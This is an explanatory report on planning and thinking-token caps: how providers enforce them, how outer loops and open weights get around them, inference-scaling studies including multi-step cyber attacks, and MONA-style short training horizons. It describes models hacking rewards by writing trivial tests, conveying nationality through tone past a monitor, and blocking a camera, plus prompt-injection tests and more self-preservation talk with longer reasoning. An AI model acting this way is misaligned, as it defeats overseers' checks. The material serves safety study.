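None of these settings lets a deployer put a tight planning cap on the model without also limiting its output. Suppose a deployer builds a service on Claude Opus 5.5 and wants the model to think for at most 2,000 tokens before it writes a long report. Low effort makes long thinking less likely but sets no maximum. The deployer cannot switch thinking off, because the server returns an error for any such request. Setting max_tokens to 2,000 would limit the thinking and the report combined, so if the model spent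 all 2,000 tokens thinking, there would be no report. The deployer can, however, raise effort to max by changing one word.

Claude Opus 4.5 lets customers set a budget for thinking tokens along with an effort level. Newer models decide for themselves when and how much to think, and Anthropic tells customers that they do not set a budget for these models. The rules for switching thinking off also vary. On Claude Haiku 5.5, customers can switch it off at the three lower effort levels, but the server rejects requests to do so at xhigh and max.

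A product's users also have some influence over how much the model thinks, through what they type. Anthropic advises deployers that adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message makes the model more likely to think, and that asking for a direct answer makes it less likely. Users can add such phrases themselves, so a deployer who sets the effort level to low and hides the setting doesn't fully control how much the model thinks. The effect of these phrases can depend on their exact wording.

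#### OpenAI, Google and open-weight models

OpenAI has a similar effort setting, with up to seven levels from none to max, depending on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra, its leading model, rejects requests for none, so customers cannot turn its reasoning off either. The hard limit, max_output_tokens, counts reasoning and visible text together. OpenAI warns that a response can hit this limit before any visible text appears, and recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when customers first try these models. Some models also have a more expensive pro mode, which does more work on each answer. Customers choose it separately from effort, so a low effort level doesn't rule it out.

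Google's Gemini 3 models have thinking levels, which *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* described at their introduction as relative guidelines that don't strictly guarantee token counts. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepts low, medium and high. According to *Gemini thinking*, the maximum output length is a hard cutoff that Google's infrastructure enforces, and it does not change how the model divides up its thinking. The model does not plan to fit within the limit and may be halfway through its reasoning when it gets there. The older Gemini 2.5 models accept a thinking budget in tokens, but Google Cloud calls it a soft limit.

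Some open-weight models also have effort levels. Doubleword, which hosts such models, lists the levels each one accepts in *Reasoning effort*, and Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts all seven, from none to max. Users can turn off thinking in Qwen models with a short command in the prompt. People who run these models themselves can use vLLM's thinking budget to set a precise cap, which Claude Opus 5.5 does not offer. They have better tools for restricting a model's thinking than customers of a hosted model do, but nothing obliges them to use them.

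### Ceilings on the provider's servers

A company that hosts a model can check every request before running the model. If the customer asks for a setting outside the permitted range, the server returns an error. Otherwise it runs the model and stops it at the limit. The check runs on the company's machines, so customers cannot edit it.

The Gemini 2.5 models are a clear example because their range is numerical. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts a thinking budget of between 128 and 32,768 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts between 1 and 24,576. Firebase's *ThinkingConfig interface*, part of Google's documentation for app developers, says that a budget outside the model's range causes an error. A customer of Gemini 2.5 Pro can therefore raise a budget from 1,000 tokens to 30,000 but not to 100,000. The customer also can't turn thinking off, because the minimum is 128 tokens.

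For Anthropic's models, the ceiling applies to the whole response. The highest value of max_tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5 is 128,000 at every effort level. Providers also set a looser ceiling when they decide which effort levels a model offers. Google offers no level above high for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Customers cannot exceed these ceilings, so premise 2 is only partly true for hosted models. A deployer can be unable to change a cap even when it is outside the weights. But the current ceilings are high. Anthropic describes max effort as having no constraints on token use, and offers it to ordinary customers on most of its current models. The companies present all these settings as ways to balance quality against cost and speed, but a provider could use the same checks to enforce a much lower ceiling for safety.

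### Many calls in a row

Most of these limits apply to one call, meaning one request to the model and its response. An outer loop can call the model as many times as its operator wants. If each call may use C tokens and the loop makes K calls, the system can use at most K × C tokens. For example, with a cap of 4,000 tokens per call, 250 calls can use a million tokens.

Outer loops are now standard products. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the one in its Agent SDK, a software kit that companies can use to build agents on Claude. The model receives the task and responds, often with a request to use a tool, such as reading a file or running a command. The kit runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model responds without requesting a tool. To fix a bug, an agent might run the tests in its first turn, read the relevant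 files in its second, edit the code and rerun the tests in its third, and report success in its fourth.

The company that builds the agent can limit how many turns a run takes or how much money it costs. By default, neither is limited. If the company had allowed only two turns in the example, the agent would have stopped before editing anything. But if a new message from the user is waiting when the agent reaches the turn limit, the kit begins a new turn for that message and restarts the count.

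Anthropic recommends xhigh effort for long tasks with token budgets in the millions. The provider limits Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 128,000 tokens per response, so using that much takes many calls. Fifty calls would allow up to 6.4 million tokens without any response exceeding that limit.

A loop can extend planning as well as total computation. Its first call might produce an outline for a year-long project and save it to a file. Each later call could read the file, work out one part in detail and add the result. No single call would exceed its cap, but the whole plan could contain far more reasoning than fits in one call. A loop can also run its own search by asking the model to suggest possible steps, predict what each would lead to and score the results. The operator then sets the depth and the number of rollouts in the loop's program, even if the provider fixes every setting of the model.

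A cap on each call still prevents reasoning that is too long for one call and can't be split across several. The model may also lose track of its work when it has to resume from notes, though developers have been reducing this problem. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models can access their earlier reasoning in a conversation as well as the visible text. The customer's program either passes that reasoning along in encrypted form or has OpenAI store it, so the model can continue in the next call where it stopped.

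Anthropic also offers a budget for the whole series of calls that answers one user message (*Task budgets*). The deployer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and the server keeps showing the model how much is left. The count includes what the model writes and any new tool results it reads. In one example with a budget of 100,000 tokens, three calls use 5,000, 6,800 and 7,200, which leaves 81,000. Anthropic stresses that the budget is advisory, so the model uses it to pace itself but may exceed it to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt. The deployer can change the total partway through a task, and a new message from the user, even one that just asks the model to continue, starts a fresh budget.

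A hard limit on the total requires a program that keeps count across calls. The software company Docker builds such a limit into its tool for running agents, reasoning that a cost limit that reset with every message "would not be a ceiling at all". Its budget covers a whole session, including any work that one agent hands to another. But each new session gets a new budget, and restarting the server resets the counters to zero, even if the agent resumes a saved conversation. The limit can therefore control an agent or its users, but the person who runs the server can get around it by restarting the server.

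### Who can change each limit

The table below shows what different people can do with each kind of limit when the model's developer also runs the hosted service.

| | Number in a search program | Thinking-token limiter | Effort or length instruction | Ceiling on the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a finished product | Only if the product offers a control | Only if the product offers a control | Sometimes chooses the level; can ask for more thinking in the prompt | Cannot change it |
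| Deployer on a hosted service | Can change it in its own software | Only through settings the provider offers | Chooses any level the provider offers | Cannot change it, but can make more calls |
| Customer who fine-tunes on a hosted service | Same as a deployer | Same as a deployer | Chooses the level; may also change how the model responds to it | Cannot change it, but can make more calls |
| Holder of open weights | Can change or remove it | Can change, remove or reverse it | Chooses the level; can retrain the response | Does not apply on their own machines |
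| Developer | Can change it in its own systems | Can change it on its own servers | Decides the levels and trains the response | Sets it |

Users have more control in some products than in others. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they choose the model and the effort level. The deployer of a customer-service assistant may show no such setting, in which case users can only try rewording their messages.

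A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model can change its learned response to effort levels, which an ordinary deployer cannot. In principle, the customer could train it to think at length even when a request specifies low effort. A modest amount of training can change how long a model thinks. Aggarwal and Welleck needed only a few hundred steps on a small model, and Muennighoff and colleagues taught an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length with 1,000 examples and 26 minutes of training on 16 high-end processors. Both groups had the weights, though, while a hosted customer can train only in the ways the provider permits. The new weights also stay on the provider's servers, where its token limits still apply.

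None of this restricts someone who has downloaded the weights. That person chooses the decoding code and can leave out the limiter or use it to keep the thinking from ending. A ceiling that the developer enforces on its own service does not apply to the downloaded copy. The remaining limits are practical, such as the cost of computing power and the length of text the model can handle. For these users, premises 1 and 2 are both true of every cap described in this section, with the one reservation that a learned response to an effort level is in the weights.

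Deployers of hosted models control the search depth and the number of calls in their own software, and they can choose any effort level on offer, but they cannot exceed the provider's ceiling on a single response. The provider could also limit an account's total use over a day or a month, which would restrict even an outer loop that used only that account. The provider can therefore set a planning cap that no one else can remove, as long as it enforces the cap and keeps the weights private.

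## What users gain by raising the cap

According to premise 3, people who can raise a planning cap have a reason to do so, because the system then gets better results. Researchers have tested this on board games and, more recently, on language models doing mathematics, programming, medicine and hacking. The gains range from very large to almost nothing, and in some experiments longer thinking made the results worse.

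### Search and training in board games

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied Hex, a two-player game in which each player places pieces to connect their own two sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, in which a network improves by playing against itself using tree search. Each search during training covered 64 nodes, or positions. He then had networks trained for the 9×9 board play with searches of 1 to 512 nodes.

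Larger searches made the same network substantially stronger, until its strength levelled off. Jones also found that an agent trained with ten times as much computation could reach the same standard of play with about one-fifteenth of the computation at play time. Someone with a weaker network could therefore make up for a tenfold shortfall in training by searching about fifteen times as much, for example 480 nodes instead of 32.

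That trade is attractive to someone who has downloaded a network. Another round of training takes expertise and a lot of money up front, while a bigger search only requires changing one number and using some extra computation on each move. Jones was surprised at first that training and search could substitute for each other so easily. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play across all positions.

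In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained networks of many sizes to play Connect Four. They then gave every player the same amount of computation per move, so players with larger networks could run fewer search steps. Larger networks still won, up to a size at which the trend broke. That size increased with the computation allowed per move. This suggests that a tight limit can keep users from getting the full benefit of a large network, though the experiment doesn't measure what one network gains from extra search.

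Two other details of their work show when extra search helps. For the game Pentago, they needed an opponent stronger than the agents they had trained, so they gave their best agent ten times as many search steps per move and a database of perfect opening play. In Connect Four, their largest networks, using the ordinary search, came within 10 rating points of a perfect player. With a 10-point gap, a perfect player would score about 51 percent against them, so a deeper search could add almost nothing.

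### The UK AI Security Institute's study

The broadest measurements for language models come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) reports what happens when models get far more tokens than evaluators usually allow.

Their main experiment covered three Claude models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three GPT models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. The models worked on five benchmarks:

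- FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems (12 in this study)
- Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many disciplines (100)
- TerminalBench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line (86)
- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software (100)
- HealthBench, in this case its hard version, which grades answers in medical conversations against physicians' criteria (100)

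The team also reused data from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the number of models to twelve.

Each model worked in an outer loop with a total budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per task, counting everything it read and wrote. When the conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could try again up to 999 times, but the run ended early if it kept giving the same answer. In one condition the model learned only that its answer had been saved, while in the other it learned whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, its score. Each model ran each task five times in each condition.

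The thinking budget stayed at 16,000 tokens per call, so the gains came from running the outer loop longer. A cap on each call does not prevent longer runs.

The table gives the average gain, in points, when McFadyen and colleagues raised the total budget from the usual one to their own. Where published evaluations use a range of budgets, the starting point is the highest budget in that range.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Both conditions |
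|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two large gains are averages over models that differed widely. The gain on FrontierMath was measured on only twelve problems and amounts to between one and two more problems solved.

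SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench both show a gain of 0.3 points, but for different reasons. Evaluators already allow about 16 million tokens for a SWE-Bench Pro task, and the team did not quite double that, so the small gain is little evidence of how a tight cap affects a coding agent. On HealthBench, the models gained almost nothing even though the budget rose 625-fold. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Deployers can therefore improve a coding agent's performance a lot by raising a cap of 1 million tokens, but very little by raising one that is already at 16 million.

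#### Choosing among many answers

The scoring method favours large budgets. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one, so measured performance could level off but not fall as the budget grew. Users without an answer key have to choose one answer. When only the first or the last submission counted, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it.

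Extra computation is more valuable when there is a reliable way to check the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it was not. Programmers can often check answers by running tests on the code, but people who ask for a medical opinion usually have no reliable check.

The team also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. At the full budget, using ten runs raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath the rate rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent, and three of the newer models did worse with ten runs. On FrontierMath and the two software benchmarks, ten short runs did better than one long run only when the total budget was close to its maximum.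 For work like this, a cap on the length of each run limits the user more than a cap on the number of runs.

Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. If that trend has continued in models released since March 2026, their users have more to gain from raising a cap than these figures suggest.

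### Hacking tasks and the price of a larger budget

Some of the clearest evidence of steady gains comes from cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. When the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, models solved about another 8 percent of AISI's tasks. Runs with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

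Since each doubling of the token budget brings the same gain, each gain also takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. Doubling the budget from 1 million tokens takes 1 million more, but getting the same improvement by doubling it from 32 million takes 32 million more. Past some point, the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it cannot solve. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed) first falls as the budget grows, then rises.

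AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many dependent steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models, dating from August 2024 to February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. Users needed no particular technical skill to get that improvement, which bears directly on premise 3.

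Better models mattered at least as much as bigger budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best run by any of the seven models reached step 22, and none got far on the industrial system. AISI later tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. But no model AISI tested could finish the corporate attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

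That minimum fits AISI's broader finding that the number of tokens a model needs for cybersecurity and software tasks rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. The pattern holds even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so wasteful runs do not explain it. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and may have no effect on short ones.

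### Diminishing returns and overthinking

Performance fell in a study whose scoring did allow for a decline. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two older open-weight models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They controlled thinking length by budget forcing and recorded the answers at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, in steps of 500.

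The DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 28.2 percent at 500 tokens to 46.5 percent at 4,000 and 55.8 percent at 12,000, then fell to 54.9 percent at 16,000. The other model peaked at 47.6 percent and fell to 45.8 percent. On 60 problems, these drops amount to about half a problem and one problem, so they are weak evidence of harm by themselves. The evidence is firmer on a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, where the DeepSeek model peaked at 55.6 percent with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1 percent with 16,000, a loss of about five questions.

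Zhou and colleagues also tracked how individual answers changed as the token budget grew. Beyond about 7,000 tokens on the AIME problems, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The researchers read 80 of the right-to-wrong cases and judged that in about two-thirds, the model had explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In one, the model correctly counted 220 arrangements, then raised the possibility that it had counted some twice and changed its answer to 198. On another set of mathematics problems, the best budget ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest to about 7,500 for the hardest.

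Even where performance falls at very high budgets, the early gains are far larger than the late losses. The DeepSeek model gained almost 28 points between 500 and 12,000 tokens, then lost less than one. A user therefore has strong reason to raise a 500-token cap, but no reason to go beyond 12,000 for these problems.

Models with several thinking levels show a similar pattern. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 11 models at different levels on 820 problems that combine several kinds of reasoning. On its ability scale, the weakest and strongest entries are about 3 units apart. Moving from the low level to the high one raised Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.92 and GPT-5.4 by 0.62, about the difference between two leading models. But moving from the high level to the next one up raised GPT-5.4 Pro by only 0.012, well within the margin of error. Results on problems that depended on logic and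 quantities kept improving at the upper levels, while results on those that depended on knowledge of the world improved less.

The highest setting is sometimes not the best. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 (2026) reports that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort, not max. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that earlier model's system card, notes that higher effort often turned "I don't know" into a wrong answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a general explanation that extra computation improves answers when it produces different approaches and something reliable can choose among them, not through length itself. Without those conditions, it may only repeat or amplify a mistake.

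#### Inference compute as a substitute for training

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla used published scores from many models on several benchmarks to examine whether enough thinking could make a smaller open-weight model match a much larger one (*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). For models from every half-year period he looked at, performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens. Newer models scored higher, and on most benchmarks they could use more tokens before levelling off. At any given token budget, though, models with more training still scored higher.

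He estimates that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude (a factor of 10) requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute (a factor of 25). His main example is a score of 70 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations reached it with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million. That is a factor of only 14, or nearly 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is very close to what Jones found in Hex. The two groups of models also differ in design and release date, so neither figure is precise.

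How well extra thinking tokens make up for less training compute also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. On a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On another benchmark, the smaller one gained more. A larger thinking budget can therefore bring a small model closer to a big one on fairly easy work, but on hard, long tasks, users of the bigger model tend to gain more from raising the cap.

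### Longer thinking and safety

If longer thinking also made models behave better, deployers would have a second, legitimate reason to raise a cap. Some evidence for this comes from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, in which Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much they thought. In one test, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker filled with text meant to make it answer 42. In another, an agent looked up facts on web pages that contained planted instructions.

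In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model thought for longer, although nobody had trained it against the attacks. The benefit was clearest where the rule was unambiguous. When the model had to judge whether a request was harmful, attackers could often find a wording that did not clearly break the policy, and more thinking did not reliably prevent this. Zaremba and colleagues also found that in some cases a little more thinking at first made an attack more likely to succeed, perhaps because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

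Later work qualified the result. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open-weight models also resist attacks better when budget forcing makes them think longer, but that the effect reverses if attackers can access the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra inference compute adds most robustness to models that are already robust. If so, a person running a poorly protected model would gain the least safety from raising its thinking budget.

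Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* that deep reasoning itself makes a model more likely to lose track of its instructions. They tested Qwen3 models on AIME problems in their original form and in a disturbed form, for example wrapped inside a nested scenario. The disturbance lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 9 percent with no thinking and by 33 percent with a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens. They attribute the larger drop to the growing chain of thought, which competes with the original question for the model's attention.

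They call this "alignment collapse", but this part of the study measured accuracy in mathematics. With thinking on, the model lost a larger share of a much higher score, and it still answered more of the disturbed problems correctly than with thinking off, 32.9 percent against 28.8 percent. The paper's safety results are more worrying. In most comparisons, models refused disguised harmful requests less often with thinking on than with it off, the opposite of what OpenAI's team found in its unambiguous tests.

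Longer reasoning can also make a model less accurate when nobody is attacking it. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which this happens. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with several irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning grew longer. When DeepSeek R1 chose its own length of reasoning on questions with five distractions, its accuracy was 70 percent for its shortest responses and 30 percent for its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier. On standard arithmetic tests the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned, so the study shows that such failures exist but not how common they are in ordinary use.

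Gema and colleagues also asked models about matters such as self-preservation. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in preserving itself when it reasoned for longer, while other models showed different patterns. A model's answer about being switched off is only indirect evidence of what it would do to prevent a shutdown.

The effect of longer thinking on safety therefore depends on the model, how clear the rules are, and what an attacker can see. A deployer whose agent reads untrusted web pages under clear rules could reasonably raise its thinking budget as a precaution. But if the developer had set a low budget to keep the agent from planning far ahead, raising it would remove that safeguard.

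### Where the incentive is strong

The incentive to raise a cap is strongest on long tasks whose results a computer can check, such as hard mathematics, programming and hacking. The model can use additional tokens on these tasks to test its work, find mistakes and try another approach, and the tokens cost little compared with what a success may be worth. The incentive is weak for questions that depend mostly on knowledge, for easy problems that a model solves almost at once, and for medical conversations, at least under AISI's method of testing them.

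The gain also depends on where the cap is already set. Raising a tight cap improves performance a lot with little extra computation, but the gains shrink as the cap approaches the level at which performance flattens out. Premise 3 is therefore true of the caps that would restrict a system most. A developer could set a cap so high that hardly anyone would want to raise it, but the system could then do almost all the planning that is useful to it.

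### Better performance and longer goals

These experiments all measured how often a system reached a goal that somebody else had set, not the system's goal horizon. The goal stayed the same when the budget changed. A Hex network chooses better moves when it searches 512 nodes instead of one, but the goal is still to win the game. A coding agent's goal is to pass the same tests whether it has one million tokens or 30 million.

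AISI reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the leading models' "time horizon" on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The time horizon is the length of the tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. It measures how much work a model can do, and a model could have a time horizon of 14 hours without caring about anything that happens after the task ends.

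In some systems, such as Holtman's short-sighted agent, the planning cap is also the goal horizon, so raising the cap extends the horizon. A language model's thinking budget has no such direct link to how far ahead its goals lie. A larger budget lets the model work out and carry through longer plans, which makes it better at reaching distant goals if it has them. That is a reason for concern about larger budgets, but it isn't evidence that they create distant goals.

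The nearest evidence concerns how consistently models pursue anything at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that recurs, as when a model picks the same wrong option every time. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

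incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model that steadily pursued a wrong goal would have low incoherence. In tests on science questions, programming and safety-related questions, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts had more incoherent errors even when compared with shorter attempts at the same question.

Those longer attempts arose by chance, however, whereas a person who raises a cap changes the model's reasoning budget. When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They think larger budgets may help models backtrack and correct themselves. A higher cap may therefore make a model a little more consistent, but these tasks had fixed right answers and ended when the model answered, so it had no later outcome to pursue.

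## Time horizons set during training

A user who raises a thinking budget or deepens a search doesn't change the model's weights. According to premise 4, this removes a planning cap but leaves in place a horizon that the developer set in training. Unchanged weights stay the same by definition, but the premise holds only if training made the model short-sighted and the unchanged model keeps the whole system short-sighted.

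### How an outcome changes the weights

In reinforcement learning, an outcome affects the weights by entering a score that the training program computes. One common family of methods, policy gradients, works like this:

1. The agent acts, and the program records each action and each reward.
2. For each action, the program adds up the discounted rewards from that step onward. The total is called the return.
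3. The program compares the return with what the agent usually gets from the same state.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the action more likely if the return was better than usual, and less likely if it was worse.

Suppose an action earns 1 immediately but causes a loss of 20 twelve steps later, while the alternative earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the action's return is 1 − 17.7 = −16.7, so training discourages it. With γ = 0.7, the discounted loss is only 0.28 and the return is 0.72, so training encourages the same action.

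Episode length also limits the horizon. An episode is a stretch of activity, and the program stops adding up rewards when it ends. If episodes last ten steps, the loss at step twelve isn't counted, and the action's return is 1 even without discounting. The horizon also shrinks during the episode, because the first action's return covers ten steps and the last action's covers only one. A one-step objective has the shortest horizon, since it counts only the immediate reward, which is the same as setting γ to 0.

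Developers who train language models as agents often treat a whole task as one episode and give a single reward at the end. This discards information about how much progress the agent made and when, a problem that *ProCredit* (2026) tries to fix. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, warns that spreading one reward evenly over dozens of actions credits and blames steps that did not cause the result. The method still gives training a long horizon, because the first command in a coding task becomes more or less likely depending on whether the finished program works.

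Raising the thinking budget after training does not change any of this, because the weights stay the same. But the model then takes in long stretches of its own reasoning that may be unlike anything in its training, and the rewards from training do not determine what it will do with such input.

An explicit planner is different because its own discount factor, γ, is a number in the code. A discount factor enters the weights only when someone trains a policy or value function with it. Even then, the planner can use a different one. In the workshop, a planner with γ = 1 built the machine even though it used values learned at γ = 0.8.

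### Training that looks further ahead than intended

Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee that training ignores the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its past self. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, illustrates the idea with an agent that can each day take a reward of 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. An agent trained to care only about today should always take the 1.

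Agents trained by plain policy gradients learned to be selfish. Agents trained by population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often learned to cooperate. A learner that has cooperated with its future self has more reward by the time learners are compared, so the program is more likely to copy it. The comparison therefore favors reward over a longer horizon than the updates inside each learner do, even though every learner has γ = 0.

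Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes had the same result. An agent that usually cooperates also usually collects the 10 earned by cooperating the day before, so its average reward for cooperating is high. Carlsmith reprints results for five such agents. Three learned to be selfish, and two cooperated almost 90 percent of the time.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the effect by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that a learner could not benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated content recommendation system.

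In basic training, language models learn to predict the next token, which looks like a one-step objective. But Carlsmith notes that, with the usual architecture, training also favors computations at one token that help with later ones. A developer who wants a short training horizon therefore has to examine the whole training process, including any selection among finished models.

### MONA

The most direct experiments on short training horizons are in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), by a Google DeepMind team led by Sebastian Farquhar. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires a combination of at least two steps. A human overseer may find each step harmless and miss the strategy.

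Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected sum of present and discounted future rewards. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r(now) + A(now)

where A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to give it without seeing what the action led to. To train a neural network this way, the program collects complete attempts, cuts them into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and then runs the usual update.

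The team proved that in a simplified causal model, a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval but not future ones. It therefore gains nothing from setting up a trick that would increase its reward later. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

#### Tests and code

In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers told it to be a bad programmer, because it was already so good at such problems that training would otherwise have improved it little. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem.

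With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. For a problem that required sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, passing the tests could not influence how the model learned to write them. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The team ran each kind of training ten times.

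#### Loan applications

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. The team biased the data so that accepting every Welsh applicant and rejecting every English one was always rewarded, while deciding by the applicant's finances was rewarded 70 percent of the time. Each rewarded decision earned 1 and each wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

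The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4 while rarely triggering a monitor that looked for references to nationality. It conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically when the applicant was English. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and switching the nationalities did not change its score.

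#### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a 4-by-4 grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice.

Here the researchers could vary the training horizon from 1 step to the full 50. With accurate approval, the agent did the job as intended at a horizon of 1 but learned to block the camera at longer horizons. When approval was inaccurate, the one-step agent did the task less reliably, and good performance required a somewhat longer horizon. When blocking the camera took several boxes, the cheating appeared only at longer horizons. A developer of a real system won't know how many steps the shortest harmful strategy takes, so the researchers recommend estimating that number conservatively.

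The main version of this experiment used no neural network. Its program calculated the value of each state backwards from zero, repeating the calculation M times, much as Holtman's program did with its n steps. Changing M from 1 to 50 and rerunning the program produces an agent that blocks the camera. MONA's horizon in this version is therefore a number in the code, as easy to change as any planning cap. In the versions that train a network, M is not used after training, so users cannot raise it.

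#### How much MONA promises

The MONA team says that the method removes an incentive for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee that they won't occur. Even a perfectly trained agent could carry one out by accident if the first step scored well for other reasons. The researchers still think that stumbling on a harmful strategy is much less dangerous than searching for one. They also constructed a decision problem in which an agent trained to optimize one step ahead ends up with a total reward of 91, while one trained to optimize two steps ahead ends up with −91, which shows that a longer horizon does not always bring more reward.

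MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

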